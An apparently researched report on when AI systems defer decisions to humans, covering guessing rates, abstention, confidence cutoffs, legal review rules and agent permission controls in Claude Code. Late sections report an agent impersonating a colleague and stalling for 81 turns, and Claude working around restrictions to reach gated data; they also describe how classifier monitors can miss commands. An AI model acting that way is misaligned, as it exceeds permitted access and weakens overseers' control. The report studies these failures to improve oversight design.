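On text, the error predictor had the higher AUROC for all seven models, though the gain for GPT-4o was negligible. The video tests covered those seven models and two more, and the predictor did better for only three of the nine. Each video test set had only 45 errors, so small differences there may be due to chance. But the advantage clearly didn't carry over in full to video, which was harder and also provided fewer decisions to learn from. The language models tested are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may give better or worse signals.

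Bachar and colleagues also removed each group of features in turn. For most models, removing the class probabilities raised costs the most. Removing the models' stated confidence in their answers raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%, so it is useful alongside the other features even though it is unreliable alone.

Bachar and colleagues overstate the savings from deferral because their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice. It leaves the error out of the total cost and then subtracts the cost of that error as well. They set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error and assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. Under those assumptions, a perfect rule that deferred only the machine's errors would save 36% compared with never deferring. On the text data, that would reduce the cost from $127 to about $81, but they report $38 for GPT-4o-mini.

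Their accuracy scores imply that the error predictor sent 148 decisions to reviewers and caught about 105 of the 150 errors. The combined cost of the reviews and the remaining errors is about 7% below the cost of never deferring. The best single signal sent 331 decisions to reviewers to catch about 117 errors, which would cost about 63% more than never deferring. The error predictor therefore does much better than the single signals, but with reviews this expensive it saves little over never deferring. A lower cutoff might help, because at these costs the cost rule defers a case only when the machine's chance of being right is below 36%, while the best cutoffs under their formula were near 50%.

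### Confident errors

Some errors come with high confidence, and no confidence cutoff can catch them without also deferring correct answers with the same confidence. This happens even when the confidence scores are perfectly calibrated. If 900 answers each have 99% confidence, 9 of them are wrong, and catching those 9 would take 900 reviews, or 100 per error. At $2 per review, catching each error costs $200, which is worth paying if an error costs $4,000 but not if it costs $40.

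A model that has learned something false may give it a high probability, repeat it in every sample and state it confidently, and another model trained on similar text may agree. Adding more signals of the same kind then helps little, because they all miss the same error.

Bachar and colleagues trace some confident errors to unclear rules and missing evidence. A model that has to choose between "yes" and "no" may give one with high confidence even though the rule doesn't settle the case. They therefore add two answers, one for an unclear rule and one for too little evidence. Removing the features based on these answers clearly raised costs for the two Gemini Flash-Lite models. Cases marked as having too little evidence can go to a senior reviewer, and those marked as having an unclear rule can go to whoever writes the rules. The only way to estimate how many confident errors remain is to have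 people check a random sample of the cases the machine decided.

### Changed inputs

A signal can also become less reliable after deployment. Suppose a detector catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts. If half the posts in the designer's test set are violations, 90% of the detector's flags will be correct there, but only 32% will be correct in a live stream where 5% of posts are violations. The detector's error rates are the same in both settings, but a designer who relies on the test result will be far too confident in its flags.

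This kind of change doesn't alter how the cases are ranked, so new labels and a new cutoff can fix it. New kinds of content are harder to handle because they can change the ranking too. The video results above show that a method can work less well on harder material. But Bachar and colleagues trained separately for each dataset, so the results don't show how well an error predictor trained on one stream works on another.

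The correct answer can also change while the input stays the same, as when an election changes who holds an office. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on questions whose answers had changed since training. Models that were more accurate on the answerable questions in that dataset tended to be worse at declining the outdated ones.

### How often leading models guess

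A language model can also signal doubt by *abstaining*, which means saying that it doesn't know, asking for missing details or otherwise not giving a definite answer. A system could defer every such case to a human, but this works only if the model abstains when it should, and current models differ greatly in how reliably they do so.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 for the current version, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that aren't correct, including partial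 answers and refusals. The rate therefore shows how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. The rates below come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and two other Artificial Analysis publications, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Reasoning effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
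| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

How often a model gives a wrong answer depends on how much it knows as well as on its guessing rate. At high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, so its 11% guessing rate applies to the other 42%, or about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score (correct minus incorrect answers) of 48 and a guessing rate of 50%, which imply about 65 right and 17 wrong answers per 100 questions. It knows more than Carbon, but someone who trusted every answer it gave would be misled more than three times as often.

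Higher accuracy doesn't reliably come with less guessing. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67), which together imply that it guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest guessing rates, at 8%. A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of 0%, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy. These are also questions of fact, and a model that declines to answer when it is unsure of a date may still guess whether a joke is a threat.

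### Whether reasoning training makes models abstain less

Developers train *reasoning models* to work through a problem in writing before answering. Most tests so far have found that this training makes models worse at noticing when a question has no answer. Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on false premises, and some leave out essential facts. One, for example, asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On average, the reasoning versions abstained 24% less often when they should have. They did worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects of their extra training.

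The tests also give some idea of where the change comes from. Tülu 3 is an open model whose developers published copies from each stage of training. Its abstention mostly improved while it learned from example answers and human preferences, then got worse when it trained on problems with automatically checkable answers. Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how much one reasoning model could write before answering, from 512 to 4,096 tokens (word fragments). More reasoning made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Carbon's 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort fit the same pattern, but Carbon is only one model.

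A newer comparison broadly supports these 2025 findings. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested six pairs of open models with a prompt warning that information might be missing. The ordinary models were better at abstaining than at answering, an effect that came mainly from four of the six pairs, while the reasoning models were worse at abstaining. All the reasoning models also abstained less reliably than 83 people who judged a sample of the same questions.

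Reasoning models often detect when they lack the information to answer a question. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that they identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their written reasoning, then answered anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that such models can detect unanswerable questions but fail to abstain. A deferral rule might therefore work better if it checked the reasoning for expressions of doubt instead of waiting for the model to abstain. When Kirichenko and colleagues included the reasoning in judging whether a model had abstained, they detected more uncertainty but also got more false alarms, particularly with a model trained to keep questioning itself.

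A likely cause is the way developers score answers during training. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is always the better strategy. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) calls this incentive a key limitation of the method. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) finds that training of this kind also makes models overconfident in their wrong answers, which would make the other signals less reliable too.

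The remedy is to change how answers are scored. If "I don't know" earns 0.3 points, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 30%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can cut wrong answers considerably without much loss of performance, especially in larger models. Another approach has the model state its confidence and penalises the gap between that number and the result. If the penalty is squared, the model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right. Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is trained for both at once, and they obtained better calibration at similar accuracy by separating the two objectives.

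Other researchers reward the model for identifying what is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to explain why it couldn't answer and handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger systems. Tsvilodub and colleagues penalised models for continuing to reason after establishing whether a question could be answered. Abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average, and the written reasoning became 44% shorter. Designers who can't retrain the model can use a prompt that lists when to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this also helped, with little increase in unnecessary abstentions.

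## The predefined rules that deployed systems use

A system needs a rule to turn a warning signal into a decision to keep or defer the case. Designers seldom know p, q, r and L for every case, so they usually fix a simpler rule in advance. The table lists seven common kinds of rule and the quantities each one uses, sometimes through a rough proxy.

| Rule | When a human gets the case | What it uses | What it leaves out |
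|---|---|---|---|
| Global confidence cutoff | Confidence is below a fixed value | p, and at most one average figure for r/L | q, and differences in L between cases |
| Capacity cutoff | The case is among the least confident that reviewers have time for | p, with reviewers' hours standing in for r | q, L |
| Case list | The case is of a listed type | A stand-in for L | p, q, r |
| Action list | An AI agent is about to take a listed action | A stand-in for L | p, q, r |
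| Step or spending limit | An agent has taken a set number of steps or spent a set sum | Length of the task, as a weak stand-in for p | q, r, L |
| Random audit | A random draw picks the case | r, through the share of cases drawn | p, q, L |
| Request for help | The machine asks | The machine's own sense of p | q, r, L |

None of the seven rules uses q, the reviewer's chance of being right. In effect, they treat the reviewer as reliable on every case passed to them. This can be a mistake, because cases that are hard for the machine are often hard for people too.

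### Confidence cutoffs

A global cutoff applies one number to every case. The designer can compute it from average prices, or try several values on old cases and keep the one that gives an acceptable error rate. The payments company Stripe, for example, gives each card payment a risk score. By default, its fraud tool blocks payments that score 75 or more, and merchants who pay for the fuller version can send those scoring 65 to 74 to a person. The same cutoffs apply to a $5 payment and a $5,000 payment unless the merchant adds a rule.

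Some companies do the same with language models. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. In some of these systems, a second model scores its confidence in each response, and low-scoring responses go to human experts. One such system automates the paperwork clinicians need for insurance approval, and another assists cloud engineers.

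The confidence cutoff is partly a policy choice. In January 2025 Meta announced that its software would need much higher confidence before taking content down, because it had been removing too many harmless posts. The company had come to see wrongful removals as a more serious problem, and raising the cutoff was one way to act on that.

A capacity cutoff is set by how many cases reviewers can handle. Suppose a system receives 10,000 cases a day and its reviewers can handle 500. The designer ranks the cases by confidence and defers the lowest 5%. If the last deferred case has a confidence of 78%, the cutoff is equivalent to assuming that a review costs 22% as much as an error. At $2 per review, an error would cost about $9. If 20,000 cases arrive the next day, the same 500 reviews cover only the lowest 2.5%, and the cutoff might fall to 70%. The implied cost of an error would then be under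 $7, even though the actual cost has not changed.

This rule at least uses all of the reviewers' time, and it doesn't require anyone to quantify the harm of an error. Operators can also rank the queue by factors other than confidence. Meta has described ranking posts by how severe the harm would be, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules, which takes part of L into account.

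### Types of case that always go to a person

A case list names the decisions that the machine may not make alone, however high its confidence. Meta's promise to keep people in charge of reports to law enforcement and appeals against disabled accounts is an example. Writing a case list requires no statistics, but someone must decide which mistakes would harm the organisation most.

Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025) propose a more systematic version in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*. They sort tasks into nine categories by risk (low, intermediate or high) and complexity (low, moderate or high). The AI can do simple, low-risk tasks alone. Dispensing medication is simple but high-risk, so it needs strict human oversight even when partly automated. In complex, high-risk work, people lead and the AI criticises their reasoning.

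The scheme is a proposal, and no one has tested it as a whole. Afroogh and colleagues cite work by Dai and Singh (2023) on when clinics should use AI. It was best used as a first screen for low-risk patients and as a second opinion after a specialist for high-risk patients. For some patients in between, where uncertainty was greatest, it was best not to use AI at all. A list that simply adds human involvement as risk rises would leave out this exception.

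### Human review required by law

Law is another source of case lists. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is the refusal of an online credit application. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that another law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human step in and can contest the decision.

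Article 22 therefore produces two deferral rules. By default, a human has to take a real part in every decision of the listed kind. If an exception applies, the machine can decide first, and the case goes to a human if the person affected objects. This second rule can use information that no confidence score contains, such as an applicant's knowledge that the file lists a debt they have already paid. But it helps only people who realise that something has gone wrong and object.

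Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but a company can't escape it by having an employee approve every output without looking at it. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses in hiring, credit scoring and border control. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the risk of relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. For most uses, the article doesn't require a human to decide each case. But when a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before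 anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules.

Both laws sort decisions by how much harm a mistake could do, which makes them rules about L. Neither sets a minimum accuracy for the human, so the law may require a review even when the reviewer is worse than the machine at a listed kind of decision. There can still be good reasons for the review, because a person can listen to an objection and take responsibility for the answer.

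### Actions that an agent needs approval for

With an agent, the unit of deferral is usually a single action, such as deleting a file, rather than the whole task. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for example, users can write three kinds of rule for the agent's tools. An "allow" rule lets an action through, an "ask" rule makes the agent wait for the user's approval, and a "deny" rule blocks the action. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. According to Anthropic, the program, not the model, enforces these rules, so a prompt can affect which actions the model attempts but not which ones are permitted.

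A "permission mode" governs everything that the user's own rules don't cover. In Manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most edits, commands and network connections. By November 2026, however, most interactive sessions started in auto mode, in which a second model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. (Organisations that use the configuration for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode.) Anthropic describes the classifier as blocking "anything irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment", which is a coarse stand-in for error cost. Its default list of blocked actions includes:

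- releasing software to live users
- deleting cloud storage in bulk
- sending sensitive data to outside addresses
- overwriting shared code history
- merging code that no human has approved

Editing files in the project folder, installing the software that the project lists and reading web pages normally go ahead without a prompt.

In auto mode, the program hands decisions back to the user only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total. Users can't change either number. Before that point, the agent receives the reason for each block and carries on, while the user sees a notification and can approve a retry. In an automated run with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't happen and the agent keeps working.

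The wording of an approval matters too. Telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite shared history) isn't enough, because the user has to name the specific branch of code. Each action normally needs its own approval.

No allow rule can approve a command that the program recognises as deleting a home directory or a whole disk. In auto mode, the program shows the user a prompt with a two-minute countdown and blocks the command if nobody answers. After three unanswered prompts, it blocks further deletions of this kind without prompting until the user sends a new message. Treating silence as a refusal makes sense here because delaying a deletion usually does little harm, while a wrong deletion may be permanent. The opposite default might be better for an action such as shutting off a leaking pipe.

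### Step and spending limits

Designers can also make an agent stop after a fixed number of steps, because mistakes accumulate. If each step has a 98% chance of going right and mistakes are independent, ten steps all go right 82% of the time and fifty steps only 36%. A limit on money or computing time works the same way.

Pan and colleagues provide the best evidence on how common such limits are. Besides their interviews, they ran an online survey from July to October 2025, advertised through agent-building events, a UC Berkeley course and their own professional networks. Of 306 valid responses, 86 described systems in production or in a pilot, across 26 fields, most often technology, finance and corporate services. They report that 68% of these systems run at most ten steps before a human intervenes (in one passage they write "fewer than ten"), and 47% run fewer than five.

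Every question was optional, and only 60 respondents answered the one about steps. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and this one wasn't random. Pan and colleagues warn that it probably leans towards people in their own networks. They present the results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates for the whole industry.

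In the interviews, 16 of the 20 teams described using workflows that people had laid out in advance. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Teams limited the number of steps because the problems were complex, the agents' planning was unpredictable and long runs were slow. Where they set hard limits to control delays, they typically took the numbers from rules of thumb, so a limit of ten steps gives little indication of how serious an error would be.

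The survey also describes an earlier generation of agents, built on models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. The change of default in Claude Code suggests at least some developers have since moved towards longer runs with fewer interruptions.

### Random audits and requests for help

A random audit sends a fixed share of cases to a person regardless of confidence. The teams that have a second model score each response also sample some of the high-scoring ones for review. Audits help estimate how many confident errors remain, but they are a poor way to catch errors. If reviewers check 2% of the cases the machine keeps, they will see about 2% of its mistakes.

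Small audits measure error rates badly, though. If the true error rate is 1% and reviewers check 200 cases, they have a 13% chance of finding no errors. If they check 1,000 cases, that chance is almost zero.

The machine can also start the deferral itself. An agent may ask what the user meant, and Waymo's driverless cars can ask remote staff to confirm what they see. Designers then don't have to list the difficult cases in advance, but the machine has to detect them. Language models often guess when they should abstain. Designers may also discourage questions because each one interrupts somebody. Auto mode nudges Claude Code to work without stopping for clarification, though it still asks when the user's instructions depend on it. A stricter mode for unattended runs blocks the agent's questions to the user.

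### The case for simple rules

Predefined rules are easy to set up and need no data about the reviewers. A system that estimates q separately for each reviewer and type of case needs many past decisions with known answers. With 50 reviewers and 10 types of case, getting 20 decisions for each combination takes 10,000 reviewed cases, and an estimate of 90% accuracy from 20 decisions still has a margin of error of about 13 points. Since each point of q moves the cutoff by a point, using these estimates could easily do more harm than leaving q out.

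A written rule is also easy to check. Claude Code, for example, displays all its permission rules in one place, with the settings file each one comes from. An auditor can read a case list, search the records for a listed case that the machine decided alone, and show that someone broke the rule. It is much harder to show that a trained deferral rule chose wrongly, because each decision depends on estimates that could reasonably have been different.

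Fixed rules can also be harder to manipulate than learned ones. Montreuil (2026) warns in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* that attackers may try to make a learned system send cases to weaker decision-makers, run up its costs or overload its human experts. If a fixed rule sends every request to close an account to a person, clever wording can't change where the request goes. But an attacker could still flood the reviewers with such requests, and people who know a threshold can stay just below it. For example, US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers illegally split their deposits to avoid the report.

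Rules that match the wording of a command have a similar weakness, because the same deletion can be written in many ways. Anthropic acknowledges that its check for dangerous deletions can miss some commands, and recommends using the operating system to restrict what the agent can reach. Many of the interviewed teams rely on restrictions like these. Six give their agents read-only access, and three run them in an isolated copy of the system. An agent with read-only access can't delete a database, so fewer of its actions need a human decision, though it can still mislead its users or leak data.

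### Old cutoffs and coarse categories

A cutoff that suits one model and set of cases may not suit another. Suppose a team defers every case below 90% confidence, which is 10% of its cases. The provider then releases a new model that is no more accurate but gives higher confidence scores, and the deferral rate drops to 3%. The new model now decides many cases that the old one would have deferred, with no better chance of getting them right. Pan and colleagues found that new models can break agents built around the behaviour of older ones, and that some teams therefore keep the old model running alongside the new one.

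Categories are too coarse in a different way, because the harm from an error can vary widely within almost any of them. Deleting a temporary file and deleting the only copy of a customer database are both deletions. A rule that covers all deletions makes people spend their time approving harmless ones, while a rule that covers none lets the agent destroy the database without approval.

Designers respond by adding exceptions. Claude Code's default list now has dozens of entries, some of them very specific. For example, the classifier blocks the agent from amending the last saved change to the code if someone else made that change or the agent has already shared it, but lets the agent reword the description of a change it made itself. Each exception makes the rule better reflect the actual harm an error would do, but also makes the list harder for a user to read and check.

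Exceptions can also make a setting do less than its name suggests. A developer can mark a custom tool "always_ask" so that no allow rule will approve calls to it. But according to Anthropic, auto mode can approve a call before the developer's approval step runs.

### Agents that do not stop

Rules for agents assume that a run will pause when something goes wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that did not pause. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up, sent the question to someone else and waited. It then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting, until the run ended. Only two of its 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent.

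A limit of 20 steps would have ended the wait within a few turns, but the account would already have had the wrong name. An action list that required approval for changes to user accounts would have prevented the renaming but not the wait. The two rules catch different failures, which is a reason to use both.

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The runs came from public research collections and a language model annotated them, so the figures are approximate. The typical error entered about 18% of the way through a run and became visible much later, so a human who checked after a third of the steps would often have been in time to limit the damage. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, but in most of those no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but Wang and colleagues found no case in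 which the response removed the error.

Agents may also work around a limit they have noticed. In most cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, for example to reach data that required a token or a fee. A rule that depends on the agent's cooperation is therefore much weaker than one that separate software enforces. In Claude Code, a user can tell the agent not to publish anything until they have reviewed it, and the classifier will treat that as a reason to block. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for users who need a firm guarantee.

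## Error costs that change with the context, and why rules leave them out

A confidence cutoff based on average error costs works well if most errors cost about the same, but in many settings they don't. A bank's fraud system may process a $40 purchase and a $4,000 transfer in the same second, and approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank roughly the amount paid.

### Two payments with the same risk

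Suppose a model correctly gives each of these payments a 2% chance of being fraudulent. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, blocking an honest payment costs $20 in lost goodwill, and a review costs $5. The reviewer misses 10% of frauds and wrongly blocks 2% of honest payments. The two-cost formula gives the expected loss of each option.

| | $40 purchase | $4,000 transfer |
|---|---|---|
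| Approve | $0.80 | $80.00 |
| Block | $19.60 | $19.60 |
| Defer | $5.47 | $13.39 |
| **Cheapest** | Approve | Defer |

The $13.39 is made up of $5 for the review, $8 for missed fraud (2% × 10% × $4,000) and $0.39 for honest payments the reviewer blocks (98% × 2% × $20).

A 95% confidence cutoff approves both payments, because the machine's confidence that each is legitimate is 98%. Approving the transfer loses $66.61 more on average than deferring it would. Raising the cutoff to 99% would send both payments to a reviewer and waste $4.67 on every small purchase. No confidence cutoff can treat the two payments differently, because the machine assigns them the same confidence.

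The best choice also depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer misses 30% of frauds, deferring the transfer costs $29.39 and the machine should block it, even though it is almost certainly legitimate. With the better reviewer, the machine should approve payments with this level of risk up to about $300, defer them up to about $7,100 and block anything larger. With the reviewer who misses 30%, it should defer them only between about $385 and $2,370.

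The example simplifies one from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). In Elkan's version, the bank also earns 2% of every honest payment it approves and gains $20 from every fraud it refuses. Blocking an honest $4,000 transfer then loses the bank an $80 fee, and deferring becomes the best choice with either reviewer. A designer therefore has to decide what to count as a cost before estimating its size.

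### Cost-sensitive classification

Elkan's paper sets out *cost-sensitive classification*, which chooses the decision with the lowest expected cost, as the two-cost formula does. If A is the cost of blocking an honest payment and B is the cost of approving a fraud, then with no reviewer available, the machine should block when the chance of fraud is above A/(A + B). That threshold is 33% for the $40 purchase and 0.5% for the $4,000 transfer.

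A designer can apply unequal costs by changing the mix of training examples. Elkan proves that, for an algorithm with a 50% cutoff, the designer should multiply the number of honest examples by A/B. That means keeping half of them for $40 payments and one in 200 for $4,000 payments, so every amount would need its own training set. Elkan also argues that changing the mix has little effect on some standard methods, and recommends training on the data as they are and then applying the costs to the model's probabilities.

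*Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the Python library scikit-learn, tries this on 284,807 real card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. It assumes that refusing an honest payment loses €5 and refusing a fraud gains €50. The best single cutoff was a 3% chance of fraud, compared with the library's default of 50%. On the half of the data kept for testing, the change raised the bank's profit by 1.8%, from €244,920 to €249,433. That half contained only about 246 frauds. The tutorial warns that such estimates can be unreliable and recommends confirming them with a live trial.

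Even the tuned cutoff is a compromise, because the right cutoff depends on the size of the payment. Under the tutorial's prices, it would be about 8% for a €10 payment and 2.3% for a €1,000 payment. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) derives a separate cutoff for each transaction and trains classifiers to minimise the total cost directly.

Even a small table of error costs is easy to get wrong. The table for a well-known set of German loan records assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the other two outcomes. Elkan points out that a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant is. Suppose one bank has one customer for each of the four outcomes, and another has four who all borrow and repay. Their results differ by 8, but the table puts the difference at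 6. The mistake doesn't change the best decision on any single loan, which is to refuse when the chance of default is above one in six, but it misleads anyone who compares totals.

### Why designers leave costs out

Payments are an easy case because the record includes the amount. Most datasets contain the right answer for each case but not the harm that a wrong one would do. A moderation dataset may label a comment as a threat without recording whether anyone was in danger. Even the card data don't include the cost of a refusal, so the tutorial's developers had to make up the €5 and €50. Elkan's post *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001) quotes his work with Zadrozny, which treats the cost of an error, like its probability, as something to predict for each new case. Predicting the cost requires past cases in which somebody measured it.

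The usual measures of success also leave out error costs. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy, which counts every error equally, was the most common measure at two of them. In criminal sentencing, it counts a wrongful imprisonment the same as a wrongful release. The third conference, on health, favoured AUROC, which also leaves out the cost of each error.

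Language models have the same problem. UtilityBench, from Lei and colleagues, gives each of its 15,000 questions its own error cost, and a model should decline to answer half of them. GPT-5.6 Sol got 75% of the answerable questions right and GPT-5 only 61%. But Sol declined fewer of the unanswerable ones (62% against 80%) and scored slightly lower overall (0.730 against 0.735, on a scale from 0 to 1). The best of the 20 models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 0.823 with only 62% of the answerable questions right. Because half the questions are unanswerable, the benchmark strongly rewards caution, and the ranking might be different in ordinary use. Still, a developer who looked only at accuracy on answerable questions would have missed these differences in declining and overall score.

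People also disagree about how bad each error is. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer, where a missed case can lead to death and a false alarm can lead to needless treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Suppose treatment always prevents death and always has this side effect. A man who considers the side effect 5% as bad as dying should accept treatment when his chance of having a deadly cancer is above 5%, while a man who considers it 20% as bad should wait until the chance is above 20%. If both have a 10% chance, the first should accept treatment and the second should not. Accuracy would be the right measure only for someone who thought the side effect half as bad as death.

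The person who sets the rule may not bear the consequences of its errors. In the payment example, the bank loses $20 when it wrongly blocks a transfer, but a customer whose house deposit fails to arrive could lose much more. If the full cost of a wrongful block is $200, deferring the $4,000 transfer is best even with the reviewer who misses 30% of frauds, because deferring costs $32.92 and blocking costs $196. A bank that counts only its own $20 will block the transfer. In criminal justice, wrongful detention harms the defendant and wrongful release may harm a future victim, while the agency that bought the software bears little of either harm.

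Finally, averages are hard to estimate when most of the harm comes from rare disasters. Suppose each action by an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying records worth $10 million. The expected loss is $100 per action, enough to justify a $2 review by someone who would catch the mistake. But in a trial of 1,000 actions, there is a 99% chance that nothing goes wrong and the measured cost is zero. If the disaster happens once, the measured cost is $10,000 per action, a hundred times too high.

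### Whether to put a price on harm

Some people object to pricing certain harms at all. They may think it wrong to weigh a wrongful imprisonment against reviewers' wages. They may also distrust the numbers, since a formula can make a guess look like a measurement.

A rule that leaves out error costs still implies a trade-off between errors and reviews. With a perfect reviewer, a 95% cutoff is the best rule only if an error costs as much as 20 reviews. A designer who applies it to every post is in effect assuming that cost for both a misread joke and a missed death threat. Error costs are easier to challenge when they are written down, which is a good reason to make them explicit, but it doesn't show that any particular figure is right.

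False precision is often a less serious problem than it seems, because a decision may stay the same over a wide range of error costs. In the original payment example, deferring the $4,000 transfer is the cheapest choice whether wrongly blocking it costs $14 or $3,400. Knowing only that the cost is between $20 and $1,000 would be enough to make the decision.

The rule depends only on the ratio of the costs, so people can also state their view without using money. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read literally as a cost ratio, this means convicting only when the chance of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. When people can't agree on one ratio, Flores and colleagues propose judging a model by its average performance over a plausible range. If doctors agree that a missed disease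 is between 4 and 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the relevant cutoffs run from 20% to 5%, and the model's performance outside that range doesn't matter.

Comparisons can help produce such ratios. Lei and colleagues had language models pick, from four questions at a time, the ones where a mistake would matter most and least, then turned the choices into a scale. When 25 people did the same for 1,500 of the questions, their ranking correlated with the models' at 0.71. That is good enough for a first draft of the scale, but a person should check the entries where a mistake would be serious.

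For some harms, a designer may prefer a *hard limit*, such as a rule that nobody goes to prison on a machine's decision alone. This is a case list with one entry, and it has the same effect as setting the error cost so high that no level of confidence lets the AI decide alone. But hard limits can't settle a choice between two serious harms. A court can't guarantee that it will never detain a harmless person and also never release a dangerous one, so it has to weigh the two risks.

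A *tail-risk constraint* limits the worst outcomes instead of the average. Suppose one policy costs $100 on 99 days out of 100 and $5,000 on the other day, while a second costs $160 every day. The first is cheaper on average, at $149 a day. But if the operator requires the worst 1% of days to cost no more than $1,000 on average, only the second is acceptable. Someone still has to estimate how bad the worst days can be, which is difficult because rare disasters leave little data. For an irreversible action, a hard limit may be safer.

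### How language models trade errors against reviews

When a language model decides for itself whether to ask a human, its behaviour implies a price for errors even if nobody has set one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured this price for eight models. They used four main datasets of recorded human decisions and outcomes:

- whether a guest kept or cancelled a hotel booking
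- whether a lender approved a loan
- whether people labelled a Wikipedia comment as toxic
- which of two films a viewer rated higher

Each model first made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. Each case came with a statement of how accurate a simple prediction rule was for cases of that type, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied this accuracy to estimate the level at which each model escalated half the time. The last column below uses the rule for a perfect reviewer to give the price at which that level would be the best cutoff.

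| Model | Accuracy at which it defers half the time | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No finite price |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite price |

A figure over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would defer more than half of its cases even if it were always right. None of these cutoffs is wrong, because the prompt didn't mention costs. But if a company replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept its rules the same, the cutoff would imply that an error is as bad as about 2 reviews instead of about 11. Neither model size nor model family predicted the cutoff.

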